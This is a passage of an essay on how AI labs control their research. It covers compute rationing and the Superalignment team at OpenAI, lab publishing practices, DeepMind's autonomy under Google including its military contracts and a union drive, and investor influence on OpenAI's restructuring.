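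At each stage of a project, a researcher can take a practical approach, which may move the project forward, or an alternative one, which will not. Nobody knows beforehand which of the two the researcher will prefer. The model uses five quantities:

- V is the value of success.
- p is the chance that the practical approach succeeds.
- α is the chance that the researcher prefers the practical approach.
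- R is the salary a researcher will accept when free to choose.
- z is the extra pay that would make up for having to take the approach the researcher dislikes.

The university pays R, and its researcher takes the practical approach only with probability α, so the expected gain is αpV − R. The firm always orders the practical approach. Its researchers expect to dislike that order with probability 1 − α, so they ask for R + (1 − α)z, and the firm's expected gain is pV − R − (1 − α)z. The firm does better when (1 − α)pV is larger than (1 − α)z, which simplifies to

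pV > z.

A firm should direct the work when the work's expected value is greater than what the researcher loses by giving up the choice. When it is smaller, the university does better. The researcher's tastes, α, don't affect this comparison, because a firm gains little from directing researchers who would usually have chosen the practical approach anyway, but also has to pay them little extra.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a project has three stages, each with a 50% chance of success, and ends in a product worth $2.4 million. A university pays a researcher $100,000 per stage. Researchers prefer the practical approach 75% of the time, and z, the extra pay they would need to take an approach they don't prefer, is $400,000. A firm that requires the practical approach must therefore add 25% of z to the university wage, and pays $200,000 per stage. Success at an early stage is worth what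 the project can expect to earn from the later stages, with each done by whichever organisation does it better.

| Stage | Value of success (V) | Expected value of the practical approach (pV) | University's expected gain | Firm's expected gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Third | $2,400,000 | $1,200,000 | $800,000 | $1,000,000 |
| Second | $1,000,000 | $500,000 | $275,000 | $300,000 |
| First | $300,000 | $150,000 | $12,500 | −$50,000 |

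The firm does better at the last two stages, where pV is above $400,000. It would lose money at the first stage, so only the university can afford to begin. Aghion and colleagues make the same point with a ten-stage drug worth $10 billion. If the last nine stages have a one-in-a-thousand chance of all succeeding, success at the first is worth only about $10 million, so the difference between a $100,000 salary and a $200,000 salary starts to matter.

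Moving a project to a firm too soon can also make it less likely to succeed. In one of the paper's examples, with eight stages and several researchers at each, the best plan keeps the first three stages in a university and leads to a product 7.8% of the time. If a firm takes over after the first stage, the figure drops to 4.4%, because the firm pays higher wages and so hires too few people.

Some firms give researchers considerable freedom. Aghion and colleagues mention Google and 3M, which let certain employees spend a day a week on their own interests. They explain this by distinguishing formal authority, the legal right to decide, from real authority, effective control over a decision. A manager always has formal authority, but one who does not understand a project well enough to choose between approaches has to leave the choice to the researcher, who then has real authority. Managers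 try harder to understand a project when more money depends on it, so researchers lose their freedom as the work gets closer to a product.

That is roughly what one would expect at OpenAI, which began with no product and by 2023 had one of the most popular in the world. But in the model, research is worth only what it earns. Work on AI safety may benefit the public a great deal while adding little to the company's revenue. A manager who looked only at revenue would treat it like the alternative approach, but one who believes in the mission would not, so the prediction for a mission-driven lab depends on which kind of manager chooses the research.

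The model also assumes that a firm cannot commit to leaving researchers alone. Whatever it promises when it hires them, its managers will later gain by directing their work. They can do this without giving orders, as in the paper's example, where the owner buys laboratory equipment that suits only one kind of work.

### Where universities and firms overlap

Aghion and colleagues call their models of the university and the firm extreme caricatures, and survey evidence supports that description. *Conflicting Logics?* (Sauermann and Stephan, 2013) compared more than 5,000 American researchers in the life and physical sciences.

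| | University scientists | Industrial scientists |
|---|---|---|
| Mainly do basic research | 70% | 6% |
| Very satisfied with their independence | 78% | 51% |
| Published at least one paper in five years | 92% | 62% |
| Applied for at least one patent in five years | 16% | 50% |
| Average basic salary | $81,326 | $106,081 |

University and industrial scientists do research as different in kind as the stereotype suggests, but their freedom differs less than it suggests. About half of the industrial scientists were very satisfied with their independence, and most had published recently. University scientists outside the tenure track reported significantly less independence than their tenured colleagues, perhaps because many work in groups led by someone else. Larger firms gave scientists less independence than smaller ones.

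Satisfaction with independence is only an indirect measure of freedom. Industrial scientists attached less importance to independence, so some may have been content with less of it, although Sauermann and Stephan still found a gap after allowing for this. The survey also predates the large AI labs and did not cover computer science. Even so, it undermines the assumption that a researcher who leaves a university for a company gives up all choice over their research. In an AI lab, that choice depends heavily on whether the researcher can get enough computing power.

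### Computing power as a means of control

Even the richest AI labs have too few GPUs, the specialised chips that provide most of their computing power, or "compute". Fortune (2026) reported that established labs often complain of being "compute constrained", meaning that they lack the capacity for open-ended research and for training their latest models. Newer labs have far less compute, which may be one reason some of their researchers return to established labs.

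In a 2025 podcast interview, *How OpenAI Shapes Its Research And What's Next*, OpenAI's chief research officer, Mark Chen, described how the company rations compute. Every one to two months, he and the chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, rank about 300 projects in a spreadsheet. They announce the priorities to a research staff of about 500 and allocate compute accordingly. Chen said that people try to make "backroom deals" for GPUs, and that the hardest decision is to tell someone that OpenAI can't fund a project for now.

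Most professors in expensive fields have had a project turned down by a grant panel, but they can apply to another funder, run a smaller version, or keep the idea until research fashions change. An AI lab researcher's only funder is their employer. If the lab turns down a project, the researcher may keep their title, salary and freedom to think about anything, but be unable to run the experiment. To try the idea elsewhere, they must resign and start again, because the lab owns the code and models.

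There is a good case for rationing compute centrally. If 500 researchers each got an equal share, none might have enough to test an idea at the scale where it works. Chen's example is OpenAI's decision to invest early in reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. Chen said this was unpopular at the time because existing methods were going well. A loosely coupled university could have had the idea but could hardly have committed so many resources to it. Chen also said that more of OpenAI's compute goes to exploratory research than to training the final models. But Chen is an executive with a budget to defend and so has reason to present it well, and "exploratory" research can include a lot of work on the next product.

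### The Superalignment team

In July 2023 OpenAI tried to protect one group from this rationing. It announced a team called Superalignment, led by Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, a long-standing OpenAI researcher. The team aimed to work out within four years how to control AI systems smarter than all humans combined. OpenAI publicly promised it "20% of the compute we've secured to date over the next four years".

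*OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power* (Kahn, 2024) reports, from interviews with about six people, that the team never received anything close to that share. It got an ordinary allocation in a budget that OpenAI revised every quarter. Researchers could ask for extra GPUs between budgets, but senior managers routinely refused the team's requests. Bob McGrew, the vice president of research, relayed the refusals, and Mira Murati, then chief technology officer, was among those involved in the decisions. The team published a paper in December 2023 on using a weaker AI model to control a stronger one, but one person told Kahn that the shortage held back its more ambitious ideas.

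The promise was vague enough to make the shortfall hard to prove. One of Kahn's sources said that nobody told the team whether it meant 20% in each of four years, 5% a year, or very little at first and most of it in the fourth year. The promise was also for a share of the compute that OpenAI had secured by July 2023, not of what it acquired later, and labs expand quickly. If a lab's compute triples every year (an invented rate), a fifth of what it had in 2023 is less than 1% of what it has in 2026.

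Kahn's sources were anonymous, and OpenAI did not respond to a request for comment. The sources agreed about the shortfall but not about when the trouble started. Five said compute became harder to get after November 2023, when Sutskever voted to dismiss Sam Altman, who then returned. That would mean the team suffered because its most powerful supporter had lost his standing. Another source said the problems went back to the beginning. If so, OpenAI's managers never planned their budgets around the promise. Under both accounts, the public commitment did little to protect the team's share of compute, and the sources said only Sutskever had had the influence to argue for it successfully.

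In May 2024 OpenAI announced Sutskever's departure, and Leike resigned the same week, writing that the team had been "sailing against the wind" and sometimes "struggling for compute". The company then disbanded the team and reassigned its roughly 25 remaining members. Fewer than eleven months of the four years had passed, so on the most generous reading OpenAI could still have delivered the compute later, but this was unlikely once the team that was meant to use it no longer existed.

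OpenAI presented the change as a better way to organise safety work. Altman and Greg Brockman, the company's president, replied to Leike that safety needed a tight feedback loop and rigorous testing, with more attention to models already in development than to theories about future ones. Holmes reports in *Why OpenAI’s Safety Reorg Might Actually Be a Good Idea* that the company said it was moving the researchers into its wider research arm instead of keeping them separate. This argument is reasonable, because a separate safety team can produce work that the people building the models never use. But after the move, the safety researchers must compete with everyone around them for compute, and the lab loses the one group whose budget outsiders could have asked about.

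Leike thought safety had lost out to "shiny products", and later events suggest that products can crowd out other long-term research too. The Irish Times' *OpenAI's ChatGPT push triggers senior staff exits* (2026) reported, citing ten current and former employees, that OpenAI had moved resources from experimental work to the models behind ChatGPT. Jerry Tworek, a vice president of research who had led work on reasoning models, left in January 2026. Tworek wanted to study continual learning, a model's ability to take in new information without forgetting what it knows. The American Bazaar, citing the Financial Times, reported that OpenAI repeatedly refused Tworek's requests for more resources and that the dispute ended in a stand-off with Pachocki. The Decoder's *OpenAI loses top AI researcher Jerry Tworek after seven years* quotes Tworek's farewell message about wanting to explore research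 that is "hard to do at OpenAI".

Tworek had seniority, a record of commercially valuable results and no special connection to safety, and still could not get the compute. This fits the prediction that managers take back control as the money at stake grows. It does not necessarily contradict Chen, who compared exploratory research with final training runs, whereas the employees described a change over time. It also does not prove that OpenAI chose badly, because some projects must lose out when 300 compete, and the people who leave are the ones with a complaint.

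### What the labs publish

Researchers can run only the experiments they have the compute for, and publication rules determine who sees the results. At its founding in December 2015, OpenAI said it would strongly encourage researchers to publish and would share any patents with the world. Within weeks, in an email that OpenAI released years later, Sutskever told the other founders that it would make sense to become less open as AI came closer. In its 2018 charter, OpenAI said it expected to publish less because of safety and security concerns, but to share more safety research.

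The practice then narrowed in steps. In 2019 OpenAI held back the full version of GPT-2, a model that writes text, for nine months out of concern about misuse. In 2020 its paper on GPT-3 still gave the model's size and described its training data, but outsiders could use the model only through OpenAI's service. In 2023 its report on GPT-4 left out the model's size, hardware, training compute and data, citing competition and safety. In August 2025, however, OpenAI released two models that anyone could download and run.

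Anthropic had less publishing to cut back, since its founders were wary of it from early on. In a 2023 statement of its views on safety, the company said it generally did not publish research on making models more capable, because it did not want to speed up progress. It has published a great deal about safety, including work on interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model. The two kinds of research are hard to separate, however. Training a model to follow people's preferences makes it less harmful and also much easier to sell. *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (Strauss, Moure and colleagues, 2025) notes that such work helped bring both labs' products to prominence.

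Strauss and colleagues counted papers on generative AI from January 2020 to March 2025, dividing credit for each paper among institutions in proportion to their share of its authors. By this measure, OpenAI published 64 papers and Anthropic 62, compared with 878 from Carnegie Mellon University. OpenAI's papers averaged 278 citations and Anthropic's 131, compared with 19 for Carnegie Mellon's. They also found some evidence that AI publication fell between 2023 and 2024 across the institutions they studied, most steeply at Google DeepMind.

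These counts understate what the labs disclose because they leave out system cards, the documents in which labs describe a new model's tests and risks. But a system card is a company's account of its own product, and it seldom gives outsiders enough information to repeat the tests. The counts also leave out one of OpenAI's most cited papers.

The safety argument for withholding research is that a published method cannot be taken back, and it may help someone misuse a model or help a less careful competitor catch up. The commercial argument, which Arora and Belenzon's evidence supports, is that a firm that publishes its research pays for its rivals' progress. Both arguments can apply to the same method, and even a lab's own staff may not know which mattered more in the decision to withhold it.

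However, secrecy removes the organised scepticism that Merton thought science depended on. To find a mistake in a lab's claim that a model is safe, outsiders need details of the model and records of how it behaves in use. Strauss and colleagues argue that only the labs have the records of conversations and safety incidents, which makes it nearly impossible for outsiders to check their safety research. They also found that only 4% of the companies' papers dealt with risks such as misinformation, persuasion and errors in medical or financial settings. They partly blame commercial incentives, but these can't be the whole explanation, because the figure for universities was only 6%. Academics may avoid these subjects because they lack the data, or the keyword search behind both figures may have missed relevant papers.

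A lab could address much of the safety argument for secrecy by showing sensitive results to trusted outsiders who agree not to publish the details. Withholding findings whose main danger is embarrassment would be harder to defend. Tom Cunningham, an economist who left OpenAI in September 2025, wrote in a farewell message of a "growing tension" between rigorous analysis and promoting the company, according to TechBriefly (2026). Research on AI's economic effects doesn't show anyone how to build a dangerous model, so the usual safety reason for secrecy hardly applies to it.

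Staff who want outside checking cannot simply arrange it themselves. In October 2026 OpenAI parted ways with three researchers who, it said, had broken its rules on sensitive information (CBS News, *OpenAI parts ways with 3 researchers it says mishandled sensitive information*, 2026). The three responded with a public letter (Forlini, *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*, 2026). A tenured professor who disagrees with a university about what to publish can usually publish anyway and keep the job.

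## A mission-driven lab owned by a large firm: DeepMind and Google

DeepMind's founders tried to avoid the conflict between mission and capital by finding one very rich owner. They wanted to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that can do any intellectual task at least as well as a person, and to keep a say in its use. Google bought the company in January 2014 for about $600 million. Google would pay for the research, so DeepMind would need neither customers nor new investors. The founders also negotiated conditions to protect their mission.

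DeepMind chose Google even though Facebook offered more, according to a LessWrong review of Sebastian Mallaby's *The Infinity Machine*. In *DeepMind and Google*, a 2019 article that draws on 25 sources, Hodson reports that DeepMind had plenty of cash and planned to fund its research by designing games. But Hassabis disliked raising money, and Google had computing power as well as cash.

### The conditions of the sale

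Popular Science's *Google Buys AI Startup, Hires Ethics Board To Oversee It* reported at the time that the deal required Google to create an ethics board. Hassabis said in a 2015 interview that the terms also ruled out military and intelligence uses of DeepMind's technology. Hodson later described a contract, the Ethics and Safety Review Agreement, that gave the ethics board control of DeepMind's core AGI technology, whenever it might be created. Another of Hodson's sources said that all three founders sat on the board.

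Outsiders could not check any of this. The public learned of the board through a leak, and DeepMind would not say who its members were or whether it had met, though The Guardian repeatedly asked both companies. The contract, as Hodson's source described it, also left a large gap, because Google could argue that a health app or a chatbot was not AGI. Google was likely to want many such products long before anyone built AGI.

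### Why the promises depended on the staff

Google owned all of DeepMind's shares. The sole shareholder of a British company can dismiss its directors and rewrite its constitution without anyone else's consent, so DeepMind had no control rights of its own. A contract with Google offered limited protection, because DeepMind's directors would have to sue if Google broke it, and Google could replace them first. The founders could have prevented this by giving someone outside Google the right to enforce the contract, but neither company has published the text, so outsiders can't check whether they did.

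DeepMind had staff whom Google could not easily replace. Hodson found that many of them felt closer to Hassabis and his mission than to Google, which gave Hassabis "considerable power over his sole shareholder". DeepMind also had good publicity, especially after its program AlphaGo beat a champion at the board game Go in 2016. Larry Page, the Google co-founder who ran Alphabet, which became Google's parent company in 2015, was sympathetic to DeepMind too.

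Staff can help protect a promise if breaking it would make enough of them leave. Suppose, as a hypothetical, that losing every DeepMind researcher would cost Google $10 billion, and that breaking a promise would drive out 5% of them. Google would lose about $500 million by breaking the promise, so it would keep it unless it stood to gain more. While DeepMind was mostly playing games and publishing papers, few promises were worth $500 million to break. If a competitor then threatened Google's main business and control of the lab became worth $5 billion, half the researchers would have to be ready to leave to deter Google from breaking its promise.

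Google's loss would depend heavily on which researchers left, since a few matter far more than most. Google can also discourage departures with retention bonuses and the non-compete clauses in some DeepMind contracts. Staff with bargaining power may therefore end up with higher pay but no more control over how Google uses their work.

### The health unit and the failed talks

DeepMind's health unit was an early test of the lab's autonomy. Mustafa Suleyman set it up in 2016 to build Streams, an app to warn doctors when a patient was getting worse. He promised that patient data would never be linked to Google accounts or products, and created a panel of outsiders to review the unit's work. In November 2018 Google took over the unit, and Hodson found that DeepMind had given its partner hospitals only three days' notice. DeepMind replied that no contract would move to Google without the hospital's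 consent. MIT Technology Review's *Google's decision to absorb DeepMind's health division has sparked privacy fears* described this as a weakening of DeepMind's earlier commitment.

The review panel could not prevent the takeover. One member, Mike Bracken, had already resigned in December 2017 because the panel seemed to exist for show. According to Hodson's sources, Bracken had asked for the powers of a non-executive director, and Suleyman had scoffed at the idea. DeepMind said it had no recollection of this. The panel's chair, Julian Huppert, thought the panel had been a stronger check than Bracken believed, because its members were free to speak in public.

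Meanwhile, DeepMind's leaders were asking Google for a separate legal structure. *What's going on at Google's AI unit called DeepMind?* (Singh, 2021) lists a partial spin-out and a legal form that nonprofits use among their proposals. Such changes could have given someone other than Google a legal say over the lab. After years of talks, DeepMind told its staff in late April 2021 that Google had ended the negotiations, according to a Wall Street Journal report quoted in Slashdot's *Google Unit DeepMind Tried and Failed to Win AI Autonomy From Parent*. Instead, an ethics board mostly of Google executives would review DeepMind's work.

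DeepMind's position had weakened by then. Page had stepped down in December 2019, and Sundar Pichai, whose relations with Hassabis had been tense around 2017, now ran both Google and Alphabet. Suleyman had moved to Google. Google had a second strong AI lab, Google Brain, whose researchers had helped invent the transformer, the design behind today's language models.

DeepMind also depended entirely on Google's money. It lost £282 million in 2017, and its 2019 accounts show that Google wrote off £1.1 billion of DeepMind's debts. In 2020 it reported a profit on revenue of £826 million, all of which came from other Alphabet companies. Its owner therefore decided whether it made a profit, and DeepMind could not have used those earnings to fund its independence.

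### The merger with Google Brain

OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, and Google declared a "code red" over the threat to its search business. Five months later, Google merged DeepMind with Google Brain to "significantly accelerate" its progress (Alba and Love, 2023, *Playing catch up in A.I., Google merges its DeepMind and Brain*).

Hassabis became head of the combined unit, Google DeepMind, which gave him more staff, computers and influence inside Google. In exchange, the lab took on Google's most urgent commercial task, building the Gemini models. DeepMind had previously asked to separate from Google, arguing that its research was too important for one company to control. That argument is harder to make now that Google needs the lab's main product to compete.

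The merger also gave Google more reason to keep the lab's research secret. DeepMind's researchers had complained about layers of internal approval for papers even before 2019. In April 2025 the Financial Times reported, after speaking to seven current and former researchers, that DeepMind had introduced tougher reviews and a six-month embargo on "strategic" papers about generative AI. One researcher said the lab had blocked work that made Gemini look worse than its rivals. The same person said it had also held back a paper on weaknesses in ChatGPT because publishing it might look like retaliation, so the rules did not only block papers that were unflattering to Google. A six-month embargo does little to prevent misuse, since a dangerous method is still dangerous when the embargo ends, but it gives Google a useful head start over competitors.

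### From a weapons ban to a Pentagon contract

In 2018 about 4,000 Google employees signed a petition against Project Maven, a Pentagon contract to analyse drone footage with AI, and several resigned. In response, Google abandoned the project and published AI principles that ruled out weapons, as well as surveillance that violates international norms.

In February 2025 Google removed that commitment. Hassabis, who had negotiated the military restriction in 2014, and another executive signed the post announcing the new principles. They argued that democracies should lead in AI and that companies should help governments protect national security. Hassabis may have sincerely changed his mind. Nearly 200 DeepMind staff, about 5% of the lab, had already signed a letter in May 2024 asking Google to end its military contracts.

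In April 2026 Google agreed to let the Pentagon use Gemini on classified networks for any lawful government purpose, according to Nolan's *How stalled models, missed deadlines, and staff burnout led to the unraveling* (2026). More than 580 Google employees signed a letter of protest. IBTimes UK's *'Incredibly Ashamed'* reports that they asked Google to reject all classified work, and that about 20 directors and vice presidents signed openly.

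Alex Turner, a safety researcher at DeepMind, had tried to prevent the deal. Turner wrote a proposal for limits on military and surveillance use and sent it to Hassabis, who passed it to senior policy staff. Turner recounts in Transformer that they never replied. Google signed a few weeks later without announcing the deal internally, and Turner heard about it from a group chat.

Turner had also put hope in Jeff Dean, Google's chief scientist, believing that Google would give way if Dean threatened to resign. Over 250 DeepMind employees signed a request for Dean to fight for restrictions, according to Turner's newsletter. Dean signed a court brief supporting Anthropic, which the Pentagon had penalised for refusing to drop its own limits, but the deal went ahead. Turner resigned in June. Dean left in August to found Discovery Loop, a PBC in which Google is investing. Turner concedes in *Why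 I left Google DeepMind* (2026) that no public information connects Dean's departure to the Pentagon.

Ownership by a large firm only partly explains the contract. OpenAI has no parent company and signed a similar one, and EconoTimes' *Google DeepMind Resignations Put Pentagon AI Oversight Under Scrutiny* (2026) reports that on 1 May the US government named eight companies with such agreements. Circumstances had also changed since 2018, when the protest had far more signatures and the government had not recently punished a competitor of Google's for refusing. But Google's ownership does explain why the condition that Hassabis described in 2015 could not stop the deal, because only Google could enforce it.

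### The union drive

In May 2026 DeepMind's London staff tried to get some formal power by asking Google to recognise two unions, the Communication Workers Union and Unite, for about 1,000 employees. Particle.news' *Google DeepMind Staff in London Launch Union Drive Over Military AI Deals* lists their demands as a restored ban on weapons and mass surveillance, independent ethics oversight, and a right to refuse projects on moral grounds. The founders had sought much the same limits and oversight in 2014.

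Google declined to recognise the unions voluntarily but agreed to talks through a public mediation body (Alliance News, *Google rejects DeepMind UK staff move to unionise, offers talks*, 2026). In November, after a new law gave unions a right of access to workplaces, it agreed to let another union, Prospect, recruit at its UK offices, according to Stan's *Google opens its UK offices to union recruiters* (2026).

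Resignations continued in the autumn. Sofia Liguori, a research engineer and union supporter, left in October over the military contracts (Biddle, 2026, *Google DeepMind Engineer Resigns in Protest of Pentagon Contract*). The BBC spoke to several others who had resigned or were about to (Slashdot, 2026, *Google Staff Resign In Backlash Over Its AI Contracts With Military*). Liguori also made public a clause in DeepMind's employment contract that bars staff for life from criticising the company. *Google Staffers Say They're Being Silenced From Telling the Public the Truth* (Wilkins, 2026) described growing frustration in London over such restrictions.

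*DeepMind Employees Have Leverage* (Steinhorn, 2026) reports that about 1,200 London employees were due to vote on the union by 1 December. Steinhorn's sources, all union supporters, say that management has been cautious since Liguori's resignation and plans to amend the lifelong clause, including for people who have already signed it. If they are right, one well-publicised resignation led to a concession that months of internal lobbying had not secured, though it is a small one for Google.

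Winning the vote would not give staff a say over military contracts. When British law compels an employer to recognise a union, the employer has to bargain only over pay, hours and holiday unless it agrees to more, and DeepMind is reportedly already making this argument. The organisers would have to negotiate for the right to refuse projects, and their bargaining power would again come from staff being hard to replace. Liguori thinks that AI companies could not withstand a strike, but said that DeepMind's staff are not close to one.

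### What DeepMind got from Google

DeepMind might have achieved much less if it had stayed independent. Its losses in 2017 would have alarmed most investors but were small for Google, which could wait for results as AT&T had with Bell Labs. The best argument for the sale is AlphaFold, which predicts the three-dimensional shapes of proteins. DeepMind worked on it for years without needing it to earn money, and in 2022 made predictions for about 200 million proteins freely available. Hassabis and John Jumper shared in a Nobel prize for it in 2024. An independent lab that needed revenue might have dropped the project or sold the predictions.

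Researchers who benefited from Google's support still left. Jumper went to Anthropic in June 2026, the same week that Noam Shazeer, who co-led Gemini, went to OpenAI. Google had brought Shazeer back two years earlier in a deal that reportedly cost $2.7 billion, according to Fortune. Employees told Nolan that colleagues were leaving for higher pay, out of frustration at falling behind, and to get shares in labs about to go public. A parent company that is already publicly traded can't offer that last incentive.

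Meta's research lab, FAIR, was also owned by a large technology firm, but had no known contract to protect its autonomy. Yann LeCun set it up in 2013, and for years it published freely and gave away widely used software. In 2025 Meta put its AI work under a new group, Superintelligence Labs, and that October it cut about 600 AI jobs, some of them at FAIR, while sparing the newly hired team building its next models. LeCun left soon afterwards to start a company. Google and Meta both shifted resources towards language models once competitors pulled ahead. DeepMind fared better than FAIR, probably because Google gave it the main product to build, whereas Meta gave that job to a new team.

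A single owner also makes a public fight for control unlikely. DeepMind has had nothing like OpenAI's crisis of November 2023, because nobody at the lab has the legal power to start one. Axios' *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis is stepping aside* (2026) reported that on 5 August 2026 Hassabis stepped down as chief executive to become chairman of Google DeepMind and chief scientist of Alphabet. Hassabis described this as a personal decision to make time for the big picture. The announcement came in friendly memos, with no public dispute.

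The change may have been good for the business. Gemini 3.5 Pro had missed several release dates by then, and at the end of October a newer model, Gemini 4 Carbon, led the index of Artificial Analysis, an independent testing firm, though Google said it had begun training Gemini 4 before the reshuffle. Three DeepMind engineers told Nolan that power was moving from London to Google's headquarters in California, and one called the change a "small step, but gradually continuing the trend". Google denied this and said the lab would keep its separate leadership and research autonomy. Koray Kavukcuoglu, who now runs the lab from California, reports directly to Pichai and does not have the title of chief executive.

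## How raising capital creates obligations to investors

DeepMind's founders raised the capital they needed by selling the company. OpenAI and Anthropic stayed independent and have had to raise money repeatedly. Outside investors cannot elect a majority of the directors at either lab. OpenAI's investors still got the company to change its legal structure, though they didn't have the votes to force it.

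Jeffrey Pfeffer and Gerald Salancik argued in *The External Control of Organizations* (1978), the founding text of resource dependence theory, that an organisation has to satisfy whoever supplies what it cannot do without, even if the supplier has no formal authority over it. The supplier has more power when the resource is more important, when the supplier is freer to decide who gets it, and when there are fewer other sources. A charity that gets nine-tenths of its income from one foundation may change its programmes after a hint from the foundation's staff. If the same income came from a thousand donors, no single donor could have that effect.

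Dependence can be mutual, since a supplier with one very large customer has to keep that customer happy. Organisations try to reduce their dependence by building up reserves, finding second suppliers and signing long contracts. Pfeffer and Salancik warned that these measures tend to create new dependence, as a long contract does.

Investors can influence an AI lab by attaching conditions to their money, such as a deadline for changing its legal form. They can also have influence without conditions if the lab will soon need more funding, because its managers will avoid decisions that might deter investors. Some investors also sell the lab chips or cloud computing, and their supply contracts can give them rights that their shares do not.

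### OpenAI's funding from 2015 to 2026

OpenAI's founders announced $1 billion in pledges in 2015, but OpenAI received only about $130 million in donations over the following years. Donors have no claim on profits, but they can stop giving. OpenAI says that Elon Musk withheld money in 2017 while negotiating for control, and that another donor, Reid Hoffman, covered salaries.

Investors in the for-profit subsidiary that OpenAI created in 2019 could receive profits only up to a cap. The cap for the first investors was 100 times their investment, and OpenAI said it expected lower multiples in later rounds. Anything above the caps would go to the nonprofit. Microsoft invested $1 billion in 2019 and had invested more than $13 billion by 2024. Alnoor Ebrahim, who studies nonprofit accountability, notes that Microsoft got no seat on the nonprofit's board (*In new piece, Professor Alnoor Ebrahim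 explores OpenAI's corporate shift*). But Microsoft was OpenAI's exclusive cloud provider for most of this period, and it was still able to offer jobs to OpenAI's whole staff during the crisis of November 2023.

In October 2024 OpenAI raised $6.6 billion from investors on the condition that the investment would turn into debt if OpenAI did not become a more conventional for-profit company, without profit caps. OpenAI was losing about $5 billion a year at the time, so it could hardly have repaid the money without raising more. In March 2025 the Japanese conglomerate SoftBank agreed to lead a round of up to $40 billion, which could shrink to $20 billion if OpenAI had not restructured by the end of the year. OpenAI restructured that October, and in December, as Ebrahim recounts, SoftBank completed an investment of $41 billion.

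This looks like a textbook case of resource dependence, except that OpenAI's leaders also wanted the change. According to Transformer's *What you need to know about the OpenAI restructure*, news of Altman's plan to remove the nonprofit's control broke in September 2024, before the $6.6 billion round closed. Managers who already favour a change may welcome an investor's deadline because it lets them present the change to their board as unavoidable.

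Investors did not get everything they wanted in that plan. OpenAI needed the attorneys general of California and Delaware, who oversee charities, not to object, and the nonprofit kept its power to appoint and remove the company's directors. In resource dependence terms, OpenAI depended on the two states for their non-objection as well as on investors for money.

The restructuring, which OpenAI called a recapitalisation, replaced capped profit rights with ordinary shares. The renamed OpenAI Foundation got about 26%, Microsoft about 27%, and staff and other investors about 47%. Microsoft gave up its right of first refusal on OpenAI's computing contracts, and OpenAI committed to spend $250 billion on Microsoft's cloud services, about 18 times what Microsoft had invested. Microsoft therefore stood to earn a lot as a supplier, whatever happened to the value of its OpenAI shares. Microsoft would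 also reportedly keep receiving about 20% of OpenAI's revenue until an expert panel verified that OpenAI had built AGI.

Investors then put in far more. The $122 billion round of March 2026 would alone have diluted the foundation's 26% stake to roughly 22%, assuming the valuation that The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported and that the foundation bought none of the new shares. OpenAI still needs capital. EconoTimes' *Anthropic’s IPO and Private Placement Generate $119.5 Billion* (2026) reported that its latest target for a private valuation was $1.25 trillion, down from an earlier figure.

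### Who receives the next dollar

A simplified example shows the effect of removing the caps. An investor puts $1 billion into a company that caps returns at 100 times the investment. The investor receives all the profits the company pays out until they total $100 billion, and a charity receives everything after that. If the owners replace this arrangement with ordinary shares and the charity takes 26%, the charity gets 26 cents of every dollar paid out, starting with the first.

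| Total profits paid out | Charity's total with the cap | Who gets the next dollar with the cap | Charity's total with 26% of the shares |
|---|---|---|---|
| $50 billion | $0 | The investor | $13 billion |
| $135 billion | $35 billion | The charity | $35 billion |
| $200 billion | $100 billion | The charity | $52 billion |
| $1 trillion | $900 billion | The charity | $260 billion |

Shares pay the charity more than the capped arrangement would unless the company is an enormous success. If C is the most that capped investors can receive and T is total payouts, the two arrangements pay the charity the same amount when T − C = 0.26T, or T = C/0.74. With a cap of $100 billion, this happens when total payouts reach about $135 billion.

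OpenAI's real caps differed between rounds, and it divided profits in more complicated ways. In *OpenAI Moves To Complete Potentially The Largest Theft In Human History*, Mowshowitz reports that the financial columnist Matt Levine estimated the caps totalled about $272 billion. On that estimate, and ignoring later share sales, the foundation gains from the exchange if OpenAI pays its owners less than about $368 billion over its lifetime. If OpenAI pays out $1 trillion, the foundation gets $260 billion instead of the $728 billion it would have received under the caps.

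By removing the caps on investors' returns, the exchange also made taking large risks more attractive to the investors and probably less attractive to the foundation. An investor whose returns are capped gains nothing extra from a one-in-a-hundred chance of gigantic profits, while an ordinary shareholder does. The old nonprofit, which controlled OpenAI, would have been paid only if profits were very large, so it had a financial reason to take such risks. The foundation now holds shares that lose value when a risk turns out badly.

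### A loss to the charity or a fair price

OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, once wrote that if the company succeeded, "all but a fraction is returned to the world". Mowshowitz puts the charity's loss at more than $250 billion and thinks a case exists for more than $500 billion. The loss is large even at the $500 billion valuation investors were already giving OpenAI, because most of the profits that could justify that price lay above the old caps. Critics have reached much larger figures by assuming that AGI will make OpenAI worth about $31 trillion, a calculation that Mowshowitz calls silly.

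Mowshowitz also argues that OpenAI could have sold uncapped shares to new investors and kept the old caps on money it had already received. The threat that investors would ask for the $6.6 billion back was weak, because their stakes had roughly tripled in value. This is a good objection to the claim that fundraising required the whole exchange, but Mowshowitz goes too far in saying that past investors gave nothing in return. As the table shows, they gave up part of the early profits they would have received under the caps.

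Bret Taylor, who chairs OpenAI's board, defended the exchange in *Built to benefit everyone* (2025) by arguing that it would give the foundation major resources before AGI arrives. The foundation's stake was worth about $130 billion, and it promised to spend an initial $25 billion on health and on making society more resilient to AI. Under the caps, it might have waited decades and received nothing. Money that arrives after AGI could be useless to a charity that wants to reduce AGI's dangers. Taylor's argument also depends on the company being able to raise more capital without the caps, since a smaller share of a much larger company can be worth more.

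The foundation also received a warrant, which gives it the right to more shares if OpenAI's share price rises more than tenfold after 15 years. This would return some of the profits from an enormous success to the foundation. Transformer pointed out that OpenAI had not disclosed how many shares the warrant covers, so outsiders cannot work out how much of the loss it would make up for.

Charities have held larger stakes in other companies. When Health Net, a nonprofit health insurer in California, became for-profit in 1992, regulators required it to transfer 80% of its equity to a health foundation. Mowshowitz mentions that nonprofits hold 98% of the shares in Patagonia, the clothing company, and all of Change.org. None of these companies had to raise anything like $122 billion in one round. Health Net is still an awkward precedent for OpenAI, because Health Net's regulators faced a similar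 conversion and required a share three times as large.

Whether the price was fair depends partly on the value of lasting control. Ebrahim writes that the foundation gave up nearly three-quarters of its control along with its profits, but this confuses economic rights with control rights, since the foundation still appoints every director. Mowshowitz thinks these control rights matter more than the money if they last, but that owners who give up financial rights tend to lose control later. Few people could bargain for the foundation over money or control, because nearly all its directors were also directors of the company. The two attorneys general were the closest thing it had to an independent negotiator.

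### Anthropic's partners without votes

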